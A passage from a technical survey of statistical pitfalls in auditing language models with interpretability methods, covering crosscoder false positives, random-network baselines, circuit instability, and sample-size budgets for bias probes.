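Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that a common training method makes this conclusion unreliable. The method limits how many features are active by adding an L1 penalty, which grows with a feature's activation and the length of its vectors. If a feature is weaker in the base model, the penalty can shrink its base-model vector to zero even though the feature is present there. The crosscoder may also represent one concept with a single feature in the chat model and a combination of other features in the base model.

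To detect such cases, the team measured how well each supposedly exclusive feature could explain the activations of both models. They found the scale β that best fitted the feature to each model's activations and calculated the ratio

$$\nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

The ratio is near 0 if only the chat model has the feature and near 1 if both models have it equally. In the table, a feature counts as falsely exclusive if its ratio is above 0.6. BatchTopK, the alternative training method, keeps only the strongest features in each batch and has no penalty on vector length. This is partly why Wu and Che chose it for their atlas.

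| Fine-tuned model | Exclusive features, L1 | False | Exclusive features, BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none |

BatchTopK greatly reduced false findings, but an empty list of features doesn't prove that fine-tuning changed nothing. In the medical model, 13 BatchTopK features had a ratio below 0.2, but none met the threshold for vector length. BatchTopK is also less stable. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained with the related TopK method varied more between seeds than those trained with an L1 penalty.

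Later methods still produce false positives. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserved some features for each model in advance. In a simulation with known answers, this found more of the concepts truly exclusive to one model but usually raised the false-positive rate. When they compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, most features labelled exclusive did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. They recommend the method for initial screening, followed by causal tests.

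One feature that passed such tests controlled how closely Qwen's answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions. It appeared in all five training runs, which varied the seed and the number of reserved features. This gives Wu and Che's political finding some independent support, although the two studies used different generations of Qwen. Features for narrower topics, such as the status of Taiwan, appeared in only two or three of the five runs. If a feature appears in half of runs, one crosscoder has at most a 50% chance of revealing it, while three have an 88% chance (own calculation). Each extra run also adds false positives to check.

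Barez and colleagues explain that, even when the two models share an architecture, fine-tuning can also rotate the direction that represents a feature, and current dictionary methods can't distinguish a rotated feature from a new one. They advise treating a feature's apparent exclusivity to one model as a hypothesis.

In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) tested a crosscoder designed to find small changes from fine-tuning. It found features that influenced the planted behaviour in all 10 models tested, whereas an earlier type did so in six. The earlier type's four failures are missed defects and so measure power, although the paper describes them as a false-positive rate of 40%. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a power as low as 74% (own calculation).

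To check for false alarms, the team compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. On a scale where 0.5 means that both models use a feature equally, every feature reserved for differences between the models scored between 0.492 and 0.506. The method therefore doesn't produce false differences between identical models, but this test doesn't measure how much sound models normally vary. An auditor would need to run the same test on two sound models with different harmless fine-tuning to learn how many features look exclusive to one model when neither has a defect.

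## Networks with random weights as a baseline

Few unflawed language models are available to compare a target with, but anyone can make a network with random weights in seconds. Such a network has learned nothing, so an interpretability method that finds a learned mechanism in it must be wrong. Neuroscientists ran a similar check in 2009 by putting a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it to judge their emotions. An analysis that was standard at the time found places in the brain whose activity significantly predicted the emotional situations, because it did not correct for the large number of places it tested.

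*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration on BERT, a small language model, after replacing its weights with random ones. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and averaged the activations over each sentence. They took each layer's principal components, the directions in which its activations vary most, and correlated them with whether the review was positive. Some correlations had p-values below 0.05. A probe trained on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than chance.

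The correlations are false positives from running many tests, as in the dead salmon study, and correcting for the number of tests removes them. The correction doesn't remove real effects that come from the input. A random network still turns the same word into the same numbers each time, so its activations preserve some information about which words a review contains. A probe can use this information to predict sentiment, but its success doesn't show that the network learned anything about sentiment.

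### Ranking a result among random networks

To separate what a network has learned from what was already in the input, the auditor chooses a statistic, such as a probe's accuracy. The auditor then applies the whole method, including training the probe, to the target and to B networks with the same architecture but random weights. The target's rank among them gives a p-value by the same formula as for trained reference models. Random networks need no training, so an auditor can easily make the 99 needed for a p-value of 0.01.

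An auditor can also keep the trained word embeddings (the vectors that represent words at the input) and randomise everything after them, to test whether the later layers add anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies these tests to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each.

| Task and model | Randomised part | Result against guessing | Result against random networks |
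|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, BERT | All weights | Every layer better, with large effects | No layer distinguishable |
| Parts of speech, BERT | All weights | Large effects, accuracy highest in middle layers | Only middle layers better, with much smaller effects |
| Coordinates of places, Pythia-160M | All weights except embeddings | Z ≈ 100 for the embeddings alone | Z ≈ 25 in the final layers |

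For sentiment, a failure to reach the 5% level means that at least five of the 100 random networks did as well as BERT (own calculation). BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, and its later layers did show a growing advantage. The results for parts of speech don't mean that the outer layers lack this information, since much of it is already in the embeddings and remains after passing through random layers.

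The place names show how much the choice of baseline matters. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude, and a probe still explained about 38% after the embeddings passed through random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was about 25 standard deviations, measured across random networks. That spread may be very small, so a large Z-score does not necessarily mean a large improvement.

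### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised copies. In one kind of copy, they redrew every weight matrix from a normal distribution with the trained matrix's mean and variance. In another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings. A third kind used Pythia's own weights from before training. As a negative control, they ran the trained model with each word's embedding replaced by new random noise every time the word appeared.

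For each of 100 features per SAE, a language model read texts that activated the feature, wrote a description of it, and then used the description to judge which highlighted words had activated the feature. The AUROC of these judgements was similar for trained and random models, while the control was near chance. The gap between trained and random models was wider for the smallest models than for the largest.

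A sample of 100 features can establish similarity only roughly. If AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.15 across features, comparing two samples of 100 has 80% power only to detect differences in mean AUROC of about 0.06 or more (own calculation). The team repeated the comparison with five random seeds for the 70-million-parameter model.

Another statistic, the entropy of a feature's activation across words, did separate trained models from random ones. It measures whether a feature responds to one word or many. Features became less tied to single words in later layers of trained models, but not of random ones. For example, one feature of an untrained network responded to the word "trainers", while a feature of the trained model responded to phrases about economic development. Descriptions of single-word features are easy to write and verify, which explains how random networks can score well.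 Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score can't show that SAEs find more in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing more in them.

### Random parts in a trained model

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged and randomised part of the SAE. In one version, they froze the encoder, which determines when each feature is active, at random values. In another, they froze the decoder, which holds the features' directions, in the same way. In a third, they let the decoder's directions move only a limited distance from their random starting points. These restricted SAEs scored nearly as well as fully trained ones.

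| Measure | Restricted SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding concepts with few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's knowledge | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The differences in interpretability come from single training runs, so a difference of 0.03 may be noise. The restriction on movement is also fairly loose, because the required cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees and have a component of up to 0.6 along something learned (own calculation).

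A simulation in which the true features are known gives clearer evidence that an SAE can score well on the usual measures and still fail to recover most features. The simulation generated activations from 3,200 features, most of them rare, and four types of SAE were trained on these activations. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent. An auditor using such an SAE could therefore miss a defect that is rarely active.

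For circuits, the equivalent baseline is a random circuit in the same trained model. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed testing whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour better than a chosen share of random circuits. They also ran three stricter tests on six published circuits, checking whether each circuit performs as well as the full model, whether the rest of the model fails without it, and whether all its connections are needed. The two circuits that researchers had built into models by hand passed all three tests. Of the four discovered in trained models, one passed two tests, one passed one and two passed none.

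In all three strict tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit has the desired property, so testing on less data makes it easier to pass. The same can happen under New York's rules for hiring tools.

### Learned does not mean defective

Suppose the bank's auditor can read an applicant's nationality from the target model more accurately than from any of 100 copies with random weights. This shows that training taught the model something about names and countries, but sound models learn this too, so the auditor still has to compare the target with sound trained models to test for a defect.

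A comparison with random networks can also miss a real defect. The applicant's name is part of the application, so a probe may read it from a random network almost as well as from the target. A model that rejects people because of their names does not have to represent the names more clearly than a model that ignores them. A test based on probe accuracy therefore has little power to detect this defect. Random networks are more useful for a preliminary check, in which the auditor can rule out explanations that don't depend on training before using scarce reference models.

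### How much the analyst's choices change a circuit

Even with suitable reference models, an auditor can get different explanations by analysing two models in slightly different ways. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured this variation for circuits. It applied EAP-IG to GPT-2 small and two Llama models with a billion parameters, on three simple tasks such as completing a date range with a later year. EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate how much each edge (a connection between two components) contributes to a behaviour, then keeps the most important edges.

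The team drew 100 bootstrap samples (random samples with replacement from the original dataset) to imitate the effect of a different sample of inputs, and extracted a circuit from each. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The average index was 0.561 for the bootstrap samples, 0.790 for newly generated datasets and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. The team suggests that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than to sampling noise. This explanation is incomplete, because a newly generated dataset is also a new sample and should contain the same kind of noise.

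Part of the instability comes from approximating effects with gradients. In GPT-2 small, when each edge's effect was measured exactly, the standard deviation across inputs was about half the mean. With EAP, a simpler gradient method, it often exceeded the mean. If the ratio of standard deviation to mean rises from 0.5 to 1, an auditor needs four times as many inputs to estimate an edge's average effect with the same relative precision (own calculation). More inputs would not correct any bias in the gradient approximation.

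Changing the settings had larger effects. In one of the Llama models, two circuits for the date task had 10 and 28 edges and a Jaccard index of 0.086, so they shared only three edges. Two circuits for another task shared one edge (own calculations). However, the circuits for that other task gave a different answer from the full model on 69% of inputs, so their disagreement is weak evidence of how stable a good circuit would be. Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index over at least 100 bootstrap samples exceeds 0.8.

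Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested whether such differences would change what a company tells a regulator. The study used GPT-2 small and a task where the model must work out who receives something in a sentence. Mahale combined published options for seven choices, including the discovery method, the way of disabling edges and the evaluation metric, into 15,840 runnable analyses, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement about where in the model the behaviour arises and how widely it is spread.

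Two randomly chosen analyses gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers (41.1% of analyses), and the next most common attributed it to late layers (28.5%). Using the same evaluation metric in every analysis lowered the disagreement to 59.4%. Fixing any other single choice lowered it by at most about three percentage points, and fixing the random seed, which selected the prompts, lowered it by only 0.1 points.

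Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. Among circuits of equal size, statements differed in 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for random circuits. But the 27.5% average includes 2,692 circuits with at least 5,000 edges, all of which produced the same statement. At each smaller size, 34% to 58% of pairs disagreed. The confidence interval for the overall figure, 72.5% to 73.8%, is narrow because the study ran thousands of analyses. The study covers only one model and one task, so it doesn't show how much the figure would vary between models.

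### Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

Different circuits in a target and a reference do not necessarily mean that the two models work differently, as Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) show in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They gave five Pythia models a copying task, in which a sequence of words starts to repeat and the model has to supply the next word. The task was the same in all five conditions, but the words came from one of four frequency bands in Pythia's training data or from a mixture. The team extracted three circuits per condition in each model, for a total of 75.

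The table shows how much the circuits overlapped and how useful the edges found for only one condition were on the others. To measure usefulness, the team added these edges to a core shared by all conditions, then compared the gain in accuracy on the other conditions with the gain on the condition the edges came from.

| Pythia model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain elsewhere, as share of own gain |
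|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |

Edges that seemed specific to rare words therefore helped almost as much with common ones. In the four larger models, the team also replaced a word's activations with those of a word from another band, and the output followed the replacement at least 94% of the time. They conclude that the extraction method picks one of many interchangeable circuits.

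Bayat Makou and colleagues calculated that their tests had 80% power to detect an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points for a circuit on its own band, depending on the model. They found advantages of 1.6 to 2.9 points, but these disappeared when they disabled edges in a different way. They also trained six small networks that were shown to use separate components for two rules, copying from the prompt and recalling a memorised answer. The overlap between circuits was 0.789 for the same rule and 0.211 for different rules, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The procedure can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they differ this much.

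Mahale disagrees that circuits with different edges are generally interchangeable. Pairs of circuits in that study were both right or both wrong on 60% of examples, but unrelated circuits with the same accuracy would agree about as often. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was only 0.015.

Bayat Makou and colleagues report higher agreement than Mahale, at 78 to 93% for their four larger models, but their circuits were also more accurate, at 88 to 96%. At those accuracies, two circuits that made their mistakes independently would agree on 79 to 92% of examples (own calculation). These figures therefore don't contradict Mahale's. The case for a single mechanism depends on the transfer of edges and the exchange of activations, which Mahale did not test.

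The two studies also varied different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words but kept the extraction method and its settings fixed, while Mahale changed the methods and settings and included circuits that got only about half the answers right. A low kappa might mean that the circuits use separate mechanisms, but circuits that share a mechanism could also make different errors because their edges were disabled in different ways. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether unstable circuits result from several equally valid explanations or from too little data.

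Auditors can interpret the overlap between two models' circuits only by comparing it with the overlap between repeated extractions from one model. Two extractions from Pythia-1.4B on the same frequency band had an overlap of only 0.385, so a similar value between a target and a reference would not suggest a defect. Bayat Makou and colleagues estimate that detecting the small differences between their bands takes two to five extractions per band. Their extraction pipeline took about 736 hours of GPU time, or roughly ten hours per circuit (own calculation).

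## How many sentences a bias probe needs

Linear probes take much less compute to run than circuit extractions, and their theory is simple enough that an auditor can calculate in advance how many inputs an audit needs. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) describes an auditor who has to certify that a language model does not encode gender stereotypes. On paired sentences such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", a probe for gender has an AUROC of 1.0. On a realistic collection in which about 70% of sentences mention no demographic group, the same probe on the same model scores 0.70. On a sample of 100 sentences that mention demographic groups even less often, it scores 0.55, which is not significantly better than guessing.

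The model is the same each time, so the differences come from the text and the sample size. Because the auditor is asking only about this one model, they need no reference models, and adding sentences keeps reducing the uncertainty.

### Separation and purity

Hai and Li treat the activations at one layer as clusters of points, with one cluster for sentences about men, another for sentences about women, and neutral sentences midway between them. The separation s is the Mahalanobis distance between the centres of the two gendered clusters, which is measured in standard deviations within a cluster and allows for clusters that are wider in some directions than in others. If every sentence mentions a gender and the clusters follow normal distributions, the best possible AUROC is Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 0.76 for s = 1 and 0.998 for s = 4, so an AUROC of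 1.0 shows only that s is at least about 4.

The purity α is the share of sentences that carry a marker, meaning a word such as "woman" or "Muslim" that identifies a group. An AUROC compares a random sentence labelled with one group to a random sentence labelled with the other. Both carry a marker with probability α², only one does with probability 2α(1 − α), and neither does with probability (1 − α)². If only one carries a marker, the distance between the relevant clusters is s/2. If neither does, the probe can only guess. Adding the three cases gives the purity law:

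$$\text{AUROC}_{\max} = \alpha^2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right) + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{2\sqrt{2}}\right) + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2}$$

For s = 8.3 and a purity of 30%, this is 0.09 × 1.000 + 0.42 × 0.998 + 0.49 × 0.5 = 0.754. Infinite separation would raise it only to 0.755, and a more complex probe can't exceed that limit because the neutral sentences contain no information about their labels.

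### From AUROC to a number of sentences

If the probe's scores have nothing to do with the labels, every ordering of the labels is equally likely, so the variance of the AUROC depends only on the numbers of sentences in the two groups, n₊ and n₋:

$$\sigma_0^2 = \frac{n_+ + n_- + 1}{12\,n_+ n_-} \approx \frac{1}{3n}$$

The approximation holds for two groups of equal size with n sentences in total. As in the bank's audit, 5% false alarms and 80% power require the true value to exceed 0.5 by z₁ + z₂ = 1.645 + 0.842 standard deviations. Solving for n gives

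$$n = \frac{(z_1+z_2)^2}{3\,(\text{AUROC}-0.5)^2}$$

To detect a true AUROC of 0.55, the auditor needs 6.18 / (3 × 0.0025) ≈ 824 sentences that the probe did not see in training, while 52 are enough for an AUROC of 0.70. These numbers assume groups of equal size. If one group supplies only 10% of the sentences, the auditor needs about 2.8 times as many (own calculations).

The auditor can also cross-validate by training the probe on most of the sentences, scoring the rest, and rotating until every sentence has a score. Hai and Li multiply the required number of sentences by 1.96 in this case, which gives about 1,616 and 101. Cross-validation can still require fewer sentences than a single split because it uses the same sentences for training and testing. An auditor who trains on 80% of the sentences and tests once on the remaining 20% needs 4,120 in total to have 824 for the test (own calculation).

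The table combines the budget with the purity law for the best possible probe (own calculation).

| Purity | AUROC, very large s | Held-out sentences | AUROC, s = 1 | Held-out sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.755 | 32 | 0.581 | 311 |
| 10% | 0.595 | 228 | 0.527 | 2,730 |
| 5% | 0.549 | 867 | 0.514 | 10,900 |
| 1% | 0.510 | 20,800 | 0.503 | 270,000 |

At low purity, halving the share of marked sentences roughly quadruples the number of sentences needed. An auditor who can recognise the markers can avoid this by discarding the neutral sentences. If a finished probe ranks all five marked sentences from one group above all five from the other, the p-value is already 1/252. Low purity remains an obstacle when the auditor can't tell which texts carry the signal, for example if the model infers an applicant's background from writing style.

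### Where the shortcut formula fails

Hai and Li also give a shortcut for the lowest purity that an audit can detect:

$$\alpha^* \approx \frac{2.05\,(z_1+z_2)}{s\sqrt{n}}$$

The shortcut relies on the AUROC rising in proportion to s, which it does only for small separations. The smallest separation measured with the standard sentences was 8.3. With that separation and 100 sentences, the shortcut gives 2.05 × 2.486 / (8.3 × 10) = 0.061, or about 6%.

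The exact condition gives a different answer, an α of about 16%. With 50 sentences per group, σ₀ is 0.058, so the AUROC must exceed 0.5 by 2.486 × 0.058 = 0.144. For s = 8.3, the excess under the purity law is 0.997α − 0.497α², which equals 0.144 when α = 0.157. The next table repeats the comparison for other separations, including the largest measured (own calculation).

| Separation s | Detectable purity, shortcut | Detectable purity, exact condition |
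|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 54% |
| 2.8 | 18% | 23% |
| 8.3 | 6% | 16% |
| 39.8 | 1.3% | 16% |

The paper says that the shortcut stops working at an s of about 6, and it gives a replacement without s that yields about 14% for 100 sentences. But the abstract omits this restriction. An auditor who relied on the shortcut and ran 100 sentences at 6% purity would have about 27% power instead of the expected 80%, and would need almost 600 sentences to reach 80% (own calculations).

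The abstract also says that no audit can distinguish the probe's output from chance below the threshold. This claim is too strong, because power falls gradually and the calculation covers only tests based on the AUROC. Suppose six of 100 sentences carry a marker and s is 15. The six lie 7.5 standard deviations from the centre of the neutral cluster, so they will almost certainly have the six most extreme scores, three at each end. If the labels were random, the chance that all six fell on the correct side would be about 0.016. A test that used only the six most extreme scores would detect the signal, while the AUROC dilutes it with 94 neutral sentences (own calculation). However, the auditor would need a probe that already points in the right direction, perhaps one trained on paired sentences.

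### The purity law on six models

Hai and Li tested the law on four sizes of GPT-2, on BERT, and on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For gender, race, religion and age, they inserted contrasting words into 340 contexts, such as "The man works as a…" and "The woman works as a…". This produced 680 marked sentences for each dimension. They also made 680 neutral sentences with "person" or "individual" and labelled them at random.

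All 24 combinations of model and dimension had an AUROC of 1.000 on marked sentences alone. The researchers measured s from these sentences and used it to predict the AUROC at nine levels of purity, with 300 sentences at each. The ranges in the table cover the four dimensions.

| Model | Separation s | AUROC at 30% purity | Average error of the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 10.4–18.8 | 0.699–0.713 | 0.012–0.018 |
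| GPT-2 Medium | 14.2–27.8 | 0.702–0.728 | 0.016–0.025 |
| GPT-2 Large | 16.4–33.3 | 0.691–0.716 | 0.011–0.021 |
| GPT-2 XL | 18.7–39.8 | 0.715–0.729 | 0.009–0.019 |
| BERT | 13.3–25.1 | 0.671–0.720 | 0.025–0.048 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8.3–18.5 | 0.686–0.722 | 0.011–0.028 |

The predictions were close, but they hardly tested the role of s. At 30% purity, the predicted AUROC was 0.754 or 0.755 for every combination, and a formula that used no measurements from the models would have predicted the results about as well. The results mainly confirm that neutral sentences dilute the score as expected.

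Actual probes fell short of the theoretical maximum by 0.03 to 0.08 at 30% purity because they had to learn the right direction from limited data. This shortfall increases the number of sentences needed. BERT's gender probe scored 0.671, which takes about 70 held-out sentences to detect, compared with the 32 calculated from the purity law. With 32, power would be only about 51% (own calculations). In simulations with a known separation, learned probes needed 2 to 2.5 times the theoretical purity. Making up for this with more data would take roughly four to six times as many sentences (own calculation). More flexible probes did worse. In 72 tests on the six models, linear probes detected the signal 69 times, small neural networks 53 times and kernel classifiers 46 times.

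In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) estimated how many training sentences it takes to tell two probing set-ups apart. They used the difference found in a small pilot study to set the size of the full study. Their method relies on a worst-case bound on the probe's learning error, so it requires large training sets. In one example with 4,096-dimensional representations, keeping the error within 0.05 takes about 40,000 training sentences.

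The separations also depend on the wording. When Hai and Li had a language model paraphrase the sentences, s fell by about half or more. For gender in Qwen, s dropped from 8.3 to 2.8, and the AUROC on marked sentences fell to 0.984.

### Splitting the same sentences five times

A cross-validated score depends partly on how the auditor divided the sentences. To reduce this effect, Hai and Li repeated the procedure with five random divisions and averaged the scores. An earlier version of their analysis treated the five scores as independent, which would make the standard deviation of the average σ₀/√5. To check this, they ran the whole procedure on random noise, usually 1,000 times per setting, and counted how often the test reported a signal.

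| Standard deviation assumed | False alarms at a nominal 5% |
|---|---|
| σ₀/√5 (five independent scores) | 22–32% |
| σ₀ (one score) | 7–11% |
| 1.4σ₀ (calibrated) | 2–4% |

The paper gives the first range as 22–37%, but the 37% comes from a setting that the researchers deliberately broke by reusing sentences. Even the calibrated test had a 12% false-alarm rate in that setting.

Splitting the same sentences again does not add new ones. If all five scores were identical, treating them as independent would produce false alarms 23% of the time (own calculation). *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) separates the variance of a cross-validated score into a part due to the sample of data and a part due to the random split. Repeating the split can reduce only the second part. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) found that up to 20 splits did not fix significance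 tests on small samples.

Cross-validation also made the spread of the score 17 to 31% larger than σ₀, because probes trained on overlapping sentences make related errors. Hai and Li chose the factor 1.4 to cover this increase with some margin, and its square is the 1.96 in the sentence budget. The factor applies to their procedure, so an auditor who uses a different procedure should repeat the calibration.

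### When a null result means "underpowered"

Suppose the true AUROC on the small, sparse sample is 0.55. A test on 100 held-out sentences has 22% power, so it misses the signal 78% of the time. If there were no signal, the test would find nothing 95% of the time. Because these probabilities are so close, a null result is only weak evidence that there is no signal. An auditor who initially thought a signal was as likely as not should lower its probability only from 50% to 45%. After a null result with 824 sentences, that probability would fall to 17% (own calculations).

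Hai and Li therefore recommend choosing the smallest separation of interest before the audit, measuring the purity of the text, and calculating how many sentences the test needs. If the collection has too few sentences, the auditor should report that the audit is underpowered. A null result from a large enough collection shows that a signal of the chosen size is unlikely, but not that the model is unbiased, because each of their probes covers only one contrast, such as Christian and Muslim, in one language.

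Their written procedure leaves out the factor of 1.4 when calculating the number of sentences needed but applies it when testing a cross-validated score. A collection that just meets the requirement therefore has a power of about 56% (own calculation). A null result from it would count as adequately powered even though the test misses the signal about 44% of the time.

A similar problem arises when an auditor checks whether a language model saw benchmark questions during training. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, use α for the share of questions the model has seen. Their efficacy e is the difference in a detector's average score between seen and unseen questions, divided by the standard deviation for unseen ones. The number of questions to test is approximately

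$$m \approx \left(\frac{z_1+z_2}{\alpha e}\right)^2$$

This formula has the same form as the shortcut for bias probes, and it was unreliable in practice. Shihab and colleagues used it to plan audits for nine combinations of model and text collection that had passed their validity check. They aimed for 80% power, but the actual power was between 1% and 74%. They suspect that the normal approximation fails at the small sample sizes the formula gives, though they did not isolate the cause.

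Simulating the exact test planned, using questions known to be seen or unseen, gave better results. Power was 78.5 to 92% in eight of the nine cases, and in the ninth the planner did not recommend a sample size. An auditor of bias could do the same by mixing marked and neutral sentences at the expected purity, training and testing a probe on the mixture, and repeating this for several sample sizes. This simulation would account for the extra sentences needed to learn the probe, which the formula leaves out.

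### Neutral sentences that carry stereotypes

The purity law assumes that neutral sentences carry no information about the group. Hai and Li tested this with gender-neutral sentences about 16 professions, such as nurse and mechanic. A gender probe trained only on marked sentences separated professions dominated by women from those dominated by men with an AUROC of 0.688 to 0.873 across the six models. Counting words like "woman" can therefore underestimate how much text carries a gender signal.

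This comes closer to testing for stereotypes than detecting the word "woman" does, but it rests on fewer observations than the p-values suggest. The researchers report p ≤ 0.000024 for every model, based on 160 sentences, ten for each of 16 professions. If the ten sentences for a profession receive nearly the same score, the effective sample size is 16, and an AUROC must exceed about 0.75 to be significant at the 5% level. The highest AUROC would be significant and the lowest would not (own calculation).

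### Present in the model but not necessarily used

A successful probe shows that information about a property is present in the activations. Barez and colleagues point out that later layers may never use this information, and that the probe may have found something that merely correlates with the property. In Hai and Li's sentences, much of the signal may be the marker word. When they scanned every layer of GPT-2 Small and BERT, layer 1 or 2 gave the best result in five of eight cases. Their calibration data can't rule out the marker word as the explanation, because the data is random noise and contains no words. A network with random weights would be a better comparison for testing this.

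Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, found that Mistral-7B contains some information about how demographic groups differ in their opinions but makes little use of it when predicting their survey answers. At some places inside the model, the distances between groups partly matched the real differences in their opinions, with correlations of up to 0.63. Yet replacing the entire identity in the prompt, for example a young Democrat with an older Republican, changed the predictions by less than 2% of their average error.

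Interventions can show which information affects a model's output. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a truthfulness probe in a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma. They removed SAE features and counted how often the model switched between "True" and "False". Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output changed up to 27% of answers. Removing an equal number that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. When they repeated the experiment on five resampled datasets, the gap between the first two groups was smaller, with 10.5% and 5.9% of answers changed.

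In other cases the model does use the information. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports that when language models screened job applicants, interview rates differed by up to 12% by race or gender. Neutralising the race and gender directions in the models' activations reduced the differences, typically to less than 1%. The bank's auditor could apply the same intervention to the direction that a nationality probe finds. If the loan decisions change, the model uses information along that direction, which the probe's AUROC alone cannot show.

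## Trading access against inputs and compute

An auditor can train a probe or edit activations only if the developer grants access to the model's internals. Developers often refuse, citing trade secrets and privacy. Earlier debate focused on how much access to require. Cen and Alur, for example, argued that every audit needs at least query access to the model. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how well extra queries or a larger detector can make up for missing access.

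### How a level curve gives an exchange rate

The study varies the auditor's access, data and compute. Access is how far into the model the auditor can see, starting with the final answer, then the numerical scores behind it, then the hidden layers from the output inward. Data is the number of queries. Compute is the number of parameters in the detector, a small neural network that the auditor trains on labelled examples.

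A researcher first chooses a property to audit and a measure of success, such as AUROC. The researcher then trains a detector for every combination of access ℓ, queries n and parameters p, and scores it on held-out examples. Trying several detector designs at each combination reduces the risk that a poor design makes a resource look useless. The best score at each combination is P(ℓ, n, p), and a level curve joins all combinations with the same score:

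$$P(\ell, n, p) = c$$

If one curve passes through both "little access, many queries" and "much access, few queries", an auditor can replace access with queries at that level of quality. If the curve runs parallel to the compute axis, a larger detector doesn't help. Only someone with full access and known answers can draw the curves, so they are useful for planning audits of other models. They also give only a lower bound on performance, because a better method might achieve more with the same resources.

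For each new level of access, the team froze the existing detector and added another block of neurons of about the same size. A detector with more access therefore has more parameters, which may explain some of the apparent benefit of access.

### Fairness gaps and swapped answers

The first task was to estimate a classifier's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups. The team trained 1,650 small classifiers with five input features, rewarding or penalising the gap to different degrees so that it varied widely. The team then trained the detector on 1,155 of them as reference models and tested it on 253 others.

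| Resource increased | Reduction in average error of the estimated gap |
|---|---|
| Queries, from 4 to 100 (detectors with at least 10,000 parameters) | 0.04 to 0.10 |
| Detector size, from 500 to 200,000 parameters | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Access, from predictions to all hidden layers | 0.01 to 0.03 |

Access helps little because the gap between the two groups is a property of the outputs, which the auditor already sees. The main difficulty is sampling. If the auditor simply compared the two groups' averages, the standard error would be up to 50 percentage points with four queries and up to 10 points with 100 queries (own calculation).

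The measured benefit of compute is partly due to the experiment's design. With 100 queries, the detector's input contained 5,450 numbers, so the detectors with nominal budgets of 500 and 2,000 parameters were the same network, with 5,457 parameters and layers one neuron wide. Almost any larger network would have done better.

In the second task, a dishonest developer answers a query with the classifier's response to a different input. For each query, the team chose a nearby input that the classifier assigned to the opposite class with similar confidence. They trained 1,500 classifiers, using about 1,050 as references and 240 as targets.

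With predictions alone, the AUROC stayed near 0.50, and neither more queries nor a larger detector made up for the limited access. Averaged over the other settings, access to the raw score added 0.08 to the AUROC, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first hidden layer 0.05. The first layer probably helps because it preserves details of the input that later layers discard, and the auditor can check these against the query. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but increasing the number from 100 to 1,400 added little.

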